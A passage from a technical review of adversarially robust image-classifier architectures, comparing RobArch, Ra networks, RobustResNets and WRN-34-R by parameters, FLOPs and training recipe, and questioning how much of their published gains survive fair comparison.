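The gains of the seven separate changes add up to 15.87 points, but together they brought 9.45. Every change after the first gained less in the sequence than it did alone, so a part's gain depends on which parts the network already has. The first two steps show the problem most clearly, because Peng and colleagues tested each change alone and both together:

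| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50's depths | 30.43% | 32.09% |
| New depths | 33.33% | 33.94% |

Adding depth first credits it with 2.90 points and leaves 0.61 for the groups. Adding the groups first credits them with 1.66 points and leaves 1.85 for depth. The total is 3.51 points either way, but depth's share falls from 83% to 53%. In general, if R(S) is the robust accuracy of a network with the set of changes S, the gain from a further change i is

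$$R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)$$

and this depends on S unless the changes act independently.

A fair way to divide the credit is to average each part's gain over every possible order of adding the parts, which gives its Shapley value. For the two changes above, the values are 2.38 points for depth and 1.14 for the groups. Six steps have 720 possible orders but require training only 2⁶ = 64 different networks, fewer than half of the 150 that Peng and colleagues trained in total. They could therefore have run this test, but they used their training runs to try more options for each part.

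Some changes that help alone interfere with each other when combined, as the three changes to ResNet-50's widths did. One of those, slower channel growth from stage to stage, added 1.61 points to ResNet-50 but subtracted 0.50 after the depth change. Slower growth moves channels from the last stage to the earlier ones, and the depth change had already reduced the last stage to a single block, so the two changes may be partly redundant.

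Results for SiLU were similar. In ResNet-50, switching the activation function inside the channel reweighting module from ReLU to SiLU raised robust accuracy from 32.64% to 33.63%. In the nearly finished RobArch-S, whose blocks already used SiLU, the same switch lowered it from 39.48% to 38.24%. Peng and colleagues did not explain the difference and kept ReLU in the module.

Adding one change at a time catches such conflicts when the later change makes the network worse, but it can miss better combinations. The group never retested a rejected option after changing other parts, and slower channel growth might have worked again with the new stem or with SiLU.

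### The repeat with three training seeds

*RobArch* gives one result per network, so luck in a single training run could have affected which changes were kept. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues repeated most of the RobArch sequence with different seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training), as Shihua Huang and colleagues had done on CIFAR. They trained each network three times and tested each copy three times.

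| Network | *RobArch*, 4/255 | Repeat, 4/255 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43% | 30.59% | 0.15 |
| + new depths and widths | 33.94% | 33.87% | 0.10 |
| + new stem | 34.86% | 34.90% | 0.31 |
| + channel reweighting | 36.61% | 36.43% | 0.17 |
| + SiLU | 39.48% | 39.65% | 0.27 |

The averages are within 0.18 points of the original results. They should have been clearly lower if lucky runs had decided the selection, although the three training runs may include the original one. All four steps are several times larger than the standard deviations, but those are rough estimates because the nine test results come from only three independently trained networks.

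The repeat left out the removal of the normalisation layer, the smallest step in the original sequence. With a standard deviation of 0.27 for each network, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.27^2} \approx 0.38$$

A gain of 0.40 points from one run of each network could easily be chance.

### How far Fast-AT can be trusted

Fast-AT made a search of this size practical. On the RobArch release page, Peng and colleagues report that training RobArch-S takes about 1.5 days on two Nvidia A100 GPUs with Fast-AT and five days on four with standard adversarial training. That is 3 GPU-days compared with 20, so training 150 networks of this size would have taken about 3,000 GPU-days with standard training instead of 450.

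The settings of Fast-AT matter as much as the designs being compared. Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with three perturbation limits and chose 5/255. Training with 2.5/255 instead lowered accuracy at 4/255 by 5.09 points, more than any single architecture change gained at a fixed number of parameters. They used 5/255 for every network, so a design that needed a different limit was at a disadvantage.

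A more serious weakness is catastrophic overfitting, which ruined the results for two stem variants. With a 5×5 stem kernel, ResNet-50 scored 59.59% on clean images but 0.09% at 4/255. Its clean score was 3.50 points higher than with the usual 7×7 kernel. With a 3×3 kernel, it scored 38.93% on clean images and 0.55% at 4/255.

Peng and colleagues recognised the failure as overfitting to the one-step attack, but still recommended a 7×7 kernel, citing the smaller receptive field of small kernels. The collapsed runs do not support that advice. Stems with 2×2 and 4×4 patches have kernels just as small and trained normally, so a small kernel alone does not cause the collapse. A 9×9 kernel scored 31.19%, slightly more than the 7×7 kernel. Measuring how robust the 3×3 and 5×5 versions are would require training them with a multi-step attack.

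Catastrophic overfitting also influenced the choice of depth. The group compared networks of about 25.5 million parameters, making them narrower as they became deeper.

| Blocks per stage | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2, 4, 7, 1 | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
| 4, 6, 10, 1 | 57.08% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5, 8, 13, 1 | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
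| 8, 12, 20, 2 | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10, 16, 26, 2 | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
| 20, 32, 52, 4 | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

The network with 54 blocks partly collapsed, with its clean accuracy jumping while its accuracy at 8/255 fell to 5.67%. The network with 108 blocks did not collapse, so depth alone does not determine where the failure occurs. Peng and colleagues advised deepening a network until catastrophic overfitting sets in. Their recommended depth therefore depends on the weaknesses of one-step training, and standard adversarial training might favour a deeper network.

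To check the screening method, the group trained three networks both ways. The middle one is the version of RobArch-S from before the group adopted SiLU and removed the normalisation layer.

| Network | Fast-AT, 4/255 | Standard training, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43% | 39.66% |
| Before SiLU | 36.61% | 45.67% |
| RobArch-S | 39.88% | 48.19% |

The order is the same, and most of the gain remains. Standard training reduced the first difference from 6.18 to 6.01 points and the second, from the step with SiLU, from 3.27 to 2.52. The larger reduction with SiLU fits the earlier finding by Cihang Xie and colleagues that a stronger training attack recovers some of the benefit of smooth gradients.

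Three networks are too few to validate the whole search. They would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and they differ by several points, while many of the search's choices depended on differences of less than one point. The check does support the overall improvement of RobArch-S over ResNet-50, which was 8.53 points under standard training and 9.45 under Fast-AT.

Fast-AT is much less reliable across different kinds of networks. ConvNeXt-T, which borrows several features from transformers, scored only 10.51% at 4/255 with Fast-AT, 20 points less than ResNet-50. Yet Peng and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-T that beat ResNet-50 under AutoAttack after training with a recipe suited to it. They attributed such failures to differences in optimiser, learning rate and data augmentation. A network may therefore do poorly with Fast-AT because the training settings do not suit it, even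 when a better recipe would make it robust.

### RobArch and the Ra networks

*Robust Principles* presents Ra ResNet-50, Ra ResNet-101 and Ra WRN-101-2 for ImageNet. These are almost certainly RobArch-S, RobArch-M and RobArch-L under new names. After standard adversarial training, each pair has the same scores to two decimal places on clean images, under AutoAttack, and under 100-step PGD at three perturbation limits. For example, RobArch-S and Ra ResNet-50 both score 70.17% on clean images and 47.77% under PGD at 4/255. Scores usually differ by a tenth of a point or more when the same design is trained twice, so 15 exact matches point to the same trained networks.

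The Fast-AT scores of the two larger pairs also match exactly. Ra ResNet-50 scores 39.65%, slightly below RobArch-S at 39.88%, because its score is the average of the three-seed repeat, which kept the normalisation layer. The weight files that Peng and colleagues released for the two families have the same three sizes, 210, 368 and 834 megabytes.

The published dimensions of the RobArch and Ra networks seem to disagree because the group counted channels differently. The 3×3 convolutions of RobArch-L have 128, 256, 504 and 1,008 channels in the four stages, divided into two groups. *Robust Principles* lists the number of channels in each group for Ra WRN-101-2, which is 64, 128, 252 and 504. Doubling the listed widths of all three Ra networks, and counting parameters for blocks with two groups and one fewer normalisation layer, gives 26.14, 45.90 and 104.07 million parameters, exactly the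 sizes that Peng and colleagues gave for RobArch-S, M and L.

The full widths also change the width-to-depth ratios. Ra ResNet-50 has a ratio of 18.0 instead of 8.99, and the two larger networks have ratios of 15.2 and 23.2. All three are above the recommended range of 7.5 to 13.5, unless that range is based on channels per group. They are still below ResNet-50's 32, so they are consistent with the general preference for deeper, narrower networks, but their success does not confirm the recommended range.

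RobArch-M is both deeper and wider than RobArch-S. The 3×3 convolutions in its first stage have 84 channels, compared with 72 in RobArch-S, and its other stages are wider by a similar proportion. Its advantage over the version with added width alone therefore supports adding both depth and width, rather than depth alone.

*Robust Principles* does not independently confirm the RobArch results on ImageNet. Most of its tests of single changes also repeat figures from the earlier paper, with gains recalculated against the new ResNet-50 average. Its new ImageNet evidence includes the three-seed repeat, the overlapping patch stems, the random sampling of depths and widths, and results for unmodified ResNet-101 and WRN-101-2 under standard adversarial training. The Ra networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no counterparts in *RobArch*, so they separately test the design principles.

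## How much of the gain is added capacity

Peng and colleagues held RobArch-S near 26 million parameters because earlier studies had let networks grow as their designs changed. But networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. WRN-34-R, RobArch and the Ra networks need more computation than the standard networks they replace, while the RobustResNets need about the same. The share of a gain attributable to design therefore depends on whether size is measured in parameters or computation, and on how much a standard network would gain from the same growth.

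### Standard networks and RobustResNets under TRADES

Shihua Huang and colleagues used TRADES to train standard wide residual networks of four sizes and, for each size, a RobustResNet with about the same number of FLOPs. They used the same training recipe for every network and averaged the results over three runs.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
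|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.20G | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.11G | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.60G | 84.93% | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0M | 10.8G | 85.80% | 55.49% | 27.68% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 18.6G | 85.22% | 52.63% | 26.28% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 19.1G | 85.80% | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9M | 19.9G | 86.79% | 55.84% | 28.48% |
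| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8G | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4G | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |

Standard networks gained little from size. WRN-70-16 has more than seven times the parameters and computation of WRN-28-10 but scored only 1.14 points higher on CIFAR-10, or about 0.4 points for each doubling of computation. The gains from the larger network were similarly small with other losses, as accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 1.68 points with standard adversarial training and by 0.46 with MART.

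At similar FLOPs, the RobustResNets scored 2.8 to 3.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 2.9 points higher on CIFAR-100, with little more than half the parameters. Added capacity cannot explain why the smallest, RobustResNet-A1, beat WRN-70-16 by 1.62 points on CIFAR-10, because it has a fourteenth of the parameters and uses about an eighth of the computation.

The gain is slightly larger when the networks compared have similar parameter counts instead. RobustResNet-A2 is 3.83 points ahead of WRN-28-10, A3 is 3.87 ahead of WRN-34-12, and A4 is 3.66 ahead of WRN-46-14, but each RobustResNet needs about twice the computation of its counterpart. RobustResNet-A3 and WRN-34-R are close in both parameter count and computation, and RobustResNet-A3 leads by 2.61 points.

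This comparison may have disadvantaged the standard networks because it kept the TRADES weight at 6, and Wu and colleagues had found that wide networks need a higher one. Their best WRN-34-10 used a weight of 18 and reached 56.43% under PGD-20. RobustResNet-A1 scored 58.74% with a weight of 6, so retuning probably would not close the gap, although the two results come from different groups.

RobustResNet-A1's lead is smaller against a stronger baseline. Shihua Huang and colleagues also tested AdvRush, a design from an automated search for robust networks, at 32.6 million parameters and 4.97 billion FLOPs. It scored 52.90% on CIFAR-10, which reduces the lead from 2.76 to 1.52 points. Two other search-based designs of similar size scored lower than WRN-28-10.

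The same results help separate the effect of the new block from that of the depth and width rule. With the new block, a network that keeps the depth and width of WRN-70-16 has 270 million parameters and reached 60.48% under PGD-20. RobustResNet-A4, which uses the same block and almost the same computation but follows the rule, reached 60.26% with 147 million parameters. On CIFAR-100, the rule raised the score from 33.88% to 34.25%. At this size, nearly all the added robustness therefore comes from the block, and the rule mainly saves parameters. The rule matters more in ordinary wide residual networks, where Shihua Huang and colleagues report that it adds about 2.5 points under AutoAttack and the block adds about 3. Together they add about 3.5 points, so their benefits overlap.

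### WRN-34-R by parameters and by computation

Hanxun Huang and colleagues compared WRN-34-R with WRN-34-12 because the two have similar parameter counts. WRN-34-R led by 1.63 points under AutoAttack in their own TRADES results, and by 1.26 when Shihua Huang and colleagues retrained both networks. But WRN-34-R needs twice the computation, so WRN-46-14 is a fairer comparison when computing time is the limit.

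| WRN-34-R compared with | Baseline's parameters | Baseline's FLOPs | Lead on CIFAR-10 | Lead on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.60G | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 18.6G | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8G | 0.43 | 0.19 |

At equal computation, WRN-34-R's lead shrinks by about half on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100. The remaining 0.60 points on CIFAR-10 are probably not due to chance, since the standard deviations were 0.07 points for WRN-34-R and 0.18 for WRN-46-14. A smaller last stage still saves many parameters, since WRN-46-14 needs almost twice as many to come this close.

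Hanxun Huang and colleagues suggested that reducing the last stage could lower the computation needed for adversarial training, as it does in their 10-10-4 network. But WRN-34-R doubles all the widths of that network, which quadruples its computation to almost three times that of WRN-34-10.

The extra cost is large in absolute terms because adversarial training processes each image many times. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* counts the computation of one TRADES update as about 27 forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training. The ten attack steps take about 20 of these and the loss takes six. Training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs therefore takes roughly

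$$9.6 \times 10^9 \times 27 \times 50{,}000 \times 100 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{18}$$

operations for WRN-34-12 and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for WRN-34-R.

Some later work reports both FLOPs and parameters. *GRAPE* (2026), which enlarges a network's hidden layers during adversarial training, compares its networks with a fixed ResNet-18 at similar FLOPs and also gives the parameter ratio.

### The Ra networks on CIFAR

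Peng and colleagues gave each Ra network about as many parameters as its standard counterpart but did not report FLOPs. The published depths and widths imply 9.8 billion FLOPs for Ra WRN-28-10, 16.2 billion for Ra WRN-34-12 and 60.5 billion for Ra WRN-70-16, if the stages run at the usual resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. These totals are 1.6 to 1.9 times those of the standard networks. The Ra networks have fewer channels in every stage but many more blocks in the first two, where each parameter applies at more positions.

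Ra WRN-28-10 needs about as much computation as the standard WRN-34-12, so the two make a useful pair. With standard adversarial training, the results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 37M | 5.2G | 48.45% |
| WRN-34-12 | 67M | 9.6G | 49.35% |
| Ra WRN-28-10 | 37M | 9.8G | 51.96% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8G | 50.19% |

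Ra WRN-28-10's gain falls from 3.51 points at equal parameters to 2.61 at equal computation. The model also beats WRN-70-16, which uses four times as much computation, so most of its advantage here comes from the design.

The result is different under TRADES. Ra WRN-28-10 scored 52.10%, 0.31 points above WRN-28-10. In the tests by Shihua Huang's group, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-12 raised the score by the same 0.31 points for a similar increase in computation. On CIFAR-100, both increases were 0.21 points. Under TRADES, Ra WRN-28-10 probably scores no higher than a standard network with the same computation, though it needs far fewer parameters.

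RobustResNet-A2, with 39.0 million parameters and 10.8 billion FLOPs, is only slightly larger than Ra WRN-28-10, but it scored 55.49% with TRADES, 3.4 points higher. Differences in training between the groups seem unlikely to explain the gap, since their WRN-28-10 baselines differed by only 0.13 points.

The comparison with AdvRush also depends on whether capacity is measured by parameters or computation. Peng and colleagues described Ra WRN-22-10 as about equal to AdvRush with fewer parameters, citing TRADES scores of 51.71% and 52.08%. Ra WRN-22-10 has 27 million parameters and AdvRush has 33 million, but by direct count Ra WRN-22-10 uses 7.8 billion FLOPs, more than 1.5 times as many as AdvRush.

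### Computation in the RobArch networks

RobArch-S has 2% more parameters than ResNet-50 but needs about 50% more computation. A direct count gives 6.2 billion FLOPs for RobArch-S against 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, 11.2 billion for RobArch-M against 7.8 billion for ResNet-101, and 25.5 billion for RobArch-L against 22.8 billion for WRN-101-2.

The increase in RobArch-S comes from the first change, the new depths. A bottleneck block with inner width C and outer width 4C has 17C² weights. In ResNet-50, C doubles from one stage to the next while the height and width of the grid halve, so apart from the first block of each stage, every block needs the same amount of computation:

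$$17C^2HW = 17 \times 64^2 \times 56^2 \approx 218 \text{ million operations}$$

A block in the last stage has 64 times as many weights as one in the first, so Peng and colleagues could remove two blocks from the last stage and add 13 to the others while barely changing the number of parameters. But this increased the total number of blocks from 16 to 27 and the computation from 4.1 to 6.5 billion FLOPs.

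Ordinary ResNets also gain accuracy from extra blocks. ResNet-101 has 17 more blocks than ResNet-50, all in the third stage, and its accuracy at 4/255 under Fast-AT is 33.90%, compared with 30.43% for ResNet-50. By linear interpolation, a standard ResNet with 27 blocks would score about 32.7%. The network with the new depths scored 33.33%, so only about 0.7 points of its 2.90-point gain over ResNet-50 remain at equal computation. It is also smaller, with 26 million parameters compared with about 38 million for a standard ResNet with 27 blocks.

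Peng and colleagues narrowed the network to offset the computation added by the later changes. Accuracy rose from 33.33% to 39.88%, while computation fell slightly, from 6.5 to 6.2 billion FLOPs. This gain of 6.55 points cannot come from extra parameters or computation.

By the same straight-line estimate, about 7.5 points of the finished RobArch-S's 9.45-point gain over ResNet-50 would remain at equal computation. With standard adversarial training, ResNet-50 scores 34.96% under AutoAttack, ResNet-101 scores 39.78% and RobArch-S scores 44.14%. About 6.5 points of that 9.18-point gain over ResNet-50 would remain, so added computation accounts for roughly 20 to 30% of the published gain. Even without interpolation, RobArch-S beats ResNet-101 by 4.36 points under AutoAttack, with fewer parameters and less computation.

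### RobArch and RegNet

Peng and colleagues also trained many standard networks on ImageNet with Fast-AT. The table adds FLOPs to some of their results. The RegNet FLOPs are the approximate figures in the networks' names, and the others are direct counts.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetX-3.2GF | 15M | 3.2G | 57.26% | 33.85% |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | 19M | 3.2G | 59.15% | 34.82% |
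| ResNet-50 | 26M | 4.1G | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| RobArch-S | 26M | 6.2G | 62.27% | 39.88% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 7.8G | 58.04% | 33.90% |
| RegNetX-8GF | 40M | 8G | 60.26% | 36.89% |
| RegNetY-8GF | 39M | 8G | 63.61% | 40.15% |
| RobArch-M | 46M | 11.2G | 64.40% | 42.06% |
| ResNet-152 | 60M | 11.5G | 61.55% | 35.85% |
| ResNet-50 with 7×7 kernels | 76M | 12.3G | 59.70% | 34.67% |
| WRN-101-2 | 127M | 22.8G | 61.63% | 36.23% |
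| RobArch-L | 104M | 25.5G | 66.08% | 43.81% |

Enlarging ResNet-50 helps, but it stays below 37% whether the added capacity comes from depth, width or larger kernels. RobArch-M beats ResNet-152 by 6.21 points with slightly less computation and 14 million fewer parameters.

But RegNetY-8GF, at 40.15%, beats ResNet-101 by 6.25 points with about the same computation and fewer parameters. It also scores slightly higher than RobArch-S on clean images and at all three perturbation limits, though it is larger. Most of RobArch's advantage over ResNets is therefore not specific to RobArch.

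Linear interpolation between the two RegNetY networks gives about 38.1% at 6.2 billion FLOPs, 1.7 points below RobArch-S. Interpolating between RobArch-S and RobArch-M gives about 40.7% at 8 billion FLOPs, half a point above RegNetY-8GF. These estimates come from single training runs, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

SiLU probably explains RobArch's remaining lead, because RegNet uses ReLU. Before RobArch-S switched from ReLU to SiLU, it had 26 million parameters, needed about the same computation as the finished network, and scored 36.61%. By the same kind of estimate, RegNetY would score about 36.7% at 26 million parameters and 38.1% at equal computation. Without SiLU, the RobArch design was therefore no better than RegNetY at equal parameters and somewhat worse at equal computation. A RegNetY with SiLU might match RobArch, but Peng and colleagues did not test one.

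The RegNet results also support individual design choices in RobArch. RegNetX-3.2GF beats ResNet-50 by 3.42 points without channel reweighting, and with fewer parameters and less computation. RegNetX has the same depth pattern as RobArch, and also uses later downsampling and grouped convolutions. RegNetY, which adds channel reweighting, scores 0.97 points higher than RegNetX at the smaller size and 3.26 points higher at the larger.

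### Running time and memory

FLOPs are an imperfect guide to running time. A graphics processor can compute many channels of one layer at once, but it has to finish that layer before it starts the next. Deep, narrow networks therefore tend to run more slowly than wide, shallow ones with the same number of FLOPs. The table compares each family with its standard counterparts and gives the number of sequential convolutions in their residual blocks.

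| New network | Standard network | Parameters, new/standard | FLOPs, new/standard | Convolutions in sequence, new | Convolutions in sequence, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R | WRN-34-12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 30 | 30 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | WRN-28-10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | about 300 | 24 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | WRN-70-16 | 0.6 | 1.0 | about 600 | 66 |
| RobArch-S | ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 81 | 48 |
| RobArch-L | WRN-101-2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 111 | 99 |
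| Ra WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 66 | 24 |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | WRN-70-16 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 142 | 66 |

The RobustResNets have the fewest parameters and FLOPs but by far the longest sequences of convolutions. The hierarchical convolution gives each block nine convolutions in a row, and RobustResNet-A1 has 35 blocks. The convolutions are also small, so each one may leave much of the processor idle. How much this slows the networks down depends on the hardware and software, and the main comparisons for the four families do not include measured running times.

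Memory use during training depends mostly on the layer outputs, which the program stores until it has computed the gradients. For WRN-28-10 with 128 images per batch and 32-bit numbers, the outputs of the convolutions take about 1.2 gigabytes, while the weights take 0.15. The early stages produce the largest outputs because they work at the highest resolution, and the new designs enlarge those stages.

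For each image, the convolutions in Ra WRN-28-10 produce 2.6 times as many values as those in WRN-28-10. The ratio is 1.9 for RobArch-S against ResNet-50 and 1.5 for WRN-34-R against WRN-34-12. A network with the same number of parameters as its baseline may therefore still need smaller batches or more processors to train.

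## How much of the gain survives stronger training on CIFAR-10

The comparisons at equal capacity mostly used basic recipes, with about 100 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Later recipes, which train for longer, average the weights and add more images, raise the robustness of standard networks by far more than any of the new designs did. The new families' leads often shrink under these recipes. However, some of the smallest leads come from comparisons with other groups' published scores, so the baseline changed as well as the training.

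### What training alone adds

The RobustBench score of a single architecture, WRN-34-10, depends heavily on how it is trained. It is 44.04% with the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, 53.08% with TRADES, and 58.04% with a 2022 method that also used no extra images.

Weight averaging is one source of such gains. After each update, the running average of the weights, θ̄, moves slightly towards the current weights θ:

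$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Researchers test the averaged network. With τ = 0.999, the value Shihua Huang and colleagues used, this network mainly reflects the last thousand or so updates. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) combined weight averaging with SiLU in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and their WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra images. Hanxun Huang and colleagues found that averaging by itself added 0.98 points on WRN-34-R.

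Data augmentation, which alters the training images to add variety, helped robustness only in combination with other changes. Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2021 that it helped when combined with weight averaging. With CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a piece of another, their WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% robust accuracy without extra images.

New images help much more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated them with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. They generated five million images of known classes and kept the million that an ordinary classifier recognised most confidently.

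An epoch in this recipe still contains 50,000 images, 15,000 of them original and 35,000 generated. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each original image about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times. The recipe also uses TRADES, weight averaging, and label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. The table gives results for WRN-28-10.

| Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | AutoAttack |
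|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 512 | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 512 | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 400 | 512 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 400 | 512 | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 400 | 512 | 64.53% |
| 20 million | 400 | 2,048 | 63.69% |
| 20 million | 800 | 2,048 | 65.66% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,048 | 67.31% |

The first million images added nine points, and the next 49 million added only about one. With 20 million images, training six times as long added 3.62 points, about as much as the best new architecture did. Image quality also matters. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.73% with WRN-28-10 after 800 epochs, using a million images from an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% with images from a newer model and almost the same training program.

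Once the network was trained with a million generated images, the five augmentation methods tested no longer improved on ordinary cropping and flipping. CutMix lowered the score from 63.35% to 62.81%.

### RobustResNet under longer training

Shihua Huang and colleagues also trained the RobustResNets with the longer recipe from their activation tests, which uses 400 epochs and weight averaging. One version added CutMix, and another added 500,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10. The table compares the results with those of standard networks that use similar amounts of computation. The last result for RobustResNet-A4 comes from RobustBench.

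| Comparison | Recipe | New network | Standard network | Lead | Source of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and WRN-28-10 | Basic TRADES | 54.42% | 51.66% | +2.76 | Same group |
| A1 and WRN-28-10 | Longer, with CutMix | 59.39% | 57.50% | +1.89 | Published score |
| A1 and WRN-28-10 | Longer, with extra images | 63.70% | 62.80% | +0.90 | Published score |
| A4 and WRN-70-16 | Basic TRADES | 56.29% | 52.80% | +3.49 | Same group |
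| A4 and WRN-70-16 | Longer, with CutMix | 61.10% | 60.07% | +1.03 | Published score |
| A4 and WRN-70-16 | With extra images | 65.79% | 65.88% | −0.09 | Published score |

Only the two comparisons with basic TRADES are matched. The other baselines come from Rebuffi's and Gowal's groups, whose training programs may have differed in small but important ways. Another version of WRN-70-16 with extra images, from Rebuffi's group, scored 66.58%, 0.79 points above RobustResNet-A4.

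Comparisons with published baselines may also understate what a new design can do. The groups that published the baselines developed their training recipes on wide residual networks, and the RobustResNets were trained with much the same settings. The published networks also used SiLU, whereas the standard RobustResNet block uses ReLU. Shihua Huang's group found that SiLU worked better than ReLU under the longer recipe, so if the RobustResNets kept ReLU, switching to SiLU might have widened their leads.

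Even so, stronger training helped large standard networks in particular. Under basic TRADES, WRN-70-16 scored only 1.14 points more than WRN-28-10. The difference was 2.57 points in the results of Rebuffi's group and 3.08 points in those of Gowal's group with extra images. Each difference comes from a single group, so a mismatch between groups cannot explain why they grew. The difference between RobustResNet-A1 and A4 stayed close to two points throughout.

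The basic recipe therefore seems to have held back the large standard networks. This would fit the finding by Wu and colleagues that wide networks need a higher TRADES weight than usual. It also weakens the earlier result that RobustResNet-A1 beats WRN-70-16 with an eighth of the computation, since A1 falls 0.68 points behind with CutMix.

Stronger training removed RobustResNet-A2's lead in robustness over WRN-70-16, but the smaller network still needs much less computation. With basic TRADES, RobustResNet-A2 was 2.69 points ahead. With CutMix, it scored 60.00% to WRN-70-16's 60.07%, using about a seventh of the parameters and just over a quarter of the computation.

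### WRN-34-R with extra images

Hanxun Huang and colleagues trained both WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 with 500,000 extra images, so their test of stronger training is better matched than the one for the RobustResNets. However, the recipe also changed the number of epochs, the learning rate schedule and the weight decay. They tested each network at its best point during training and at the end.

| Recipe | WRN-34-12, best | WRN-34-R, best | Lead at best point | Lead at end |
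|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% | +0.85 | +0.69 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | +1.63 | +2.42 |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | +1.27 | +2.22 |
| 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% | +0.60 | +0.59 |

The two columns of leads differ because of robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on the test images starts to fall while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Under TRADES, WRN-34-12 had lost 3.35 points from its peak by the end of training, and WRN-34-R had lost 2.56. With the extra images, each lost less than 0.1 points.

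Part of WRN-34-R's advantage under TRADES and MART therefore comes from overfitting less, a benefit that extra images give any network. This isn't the whole explanation, because under standard adversarial training WRN-34-R overfitted slightly more than its baseline, and its lead at the best point also fell when the group added images.

Weight averaging raised WRN-34-R with extra images from 61.56% to 62.54%, a larger gain than its 0.60-point lead over WRN-34-12. The group did not report WRN-34-12 with weight averaging, so the lead might have grown or shrunk. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, which also used extra images and weight averaging, reached 62.80% with about half the parameters and just over a quarter of the computation. It used SiLU and a different training program, so WRN-28-10 is not necessarily the better design, but the result shows that training choices can outweigh the benefit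 of a smaller last stage.

RobustResNet-A1's lead over WRN-34-R shrank much less, from 1.19 points under matched TRADES training to 1.16 points with extra images and weight averaging, although the second comparison uses WRN-34-R's published score.

### The Ra networks across training recipes

In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues tested the Ra networks with more training recipes than the other two groups used. The table shows each Ra network's lead over its standard counterpart under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The last two columns use Wang and colleagues' recipe with one million and 50 million generated images, respectively.

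| Network | Standard training | TRADES | MART | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.97 | +1.32 | +2.02 | | |
| WRN-22-10 | +2.92 | +0.65 | | | |
| WRN-28-10 | +3.51 | +0.31 | +0.51 | +3.45 | |
| WRN-34-12 | +2.43 | | | +2.88 | |
| WRN-70-16 | +1.94 | | | +1.31 | +0.38 |

Peng and colleagues described the gain as a consistent one to three points. All 14 differences are positive, but five are below one point and two are above three. The gains for WRN-28-10 vary most. Its gains follow the same pattern on CIFAR-100, at 1.50 points with standard training, 0.21 with TRADES, 0.33 with MART and 2.98 with a million generated images.

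Switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES raised WRN-28-10 by 3.34 points on CIFAR-10 but Ra WRN-28-10 by only 0.14, so the loss and the architecture seem to provide much of the same benefit. Shihua Huang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for RobustResNet-A1 under PGD-20. It led WRN-28-10 by 5.18 points with standard adversarial training, 2.84 with TRADES and 1.65 with MART. WRN-34-R and Ra ResNet-50 are exceptions, since both had larger leads with TRADES and MART than with standard adversarial training.

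TRADES alone cannot cancel the benefit of the Ra design, because the recipe with generated images also uses TRADES. SiLU, which the Ra networks use, may explain why the lead returned, because in Shihua Huang's tests it clearly helped only under the longer recipe. If the Ra networks' standard counterparts used ReLU, any advantage from SiLU would be much larger with the stronger recipe. SiLU would still not explain the 3.51-point lead under standard adversarial training.

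### Checking the Ra baselines

Peng and colleagues retrained the standard networks for the tests with one million generated images, using the same batch size and number of epochs as Wang and colleagues. The retrained networks all scored lower than the originals.

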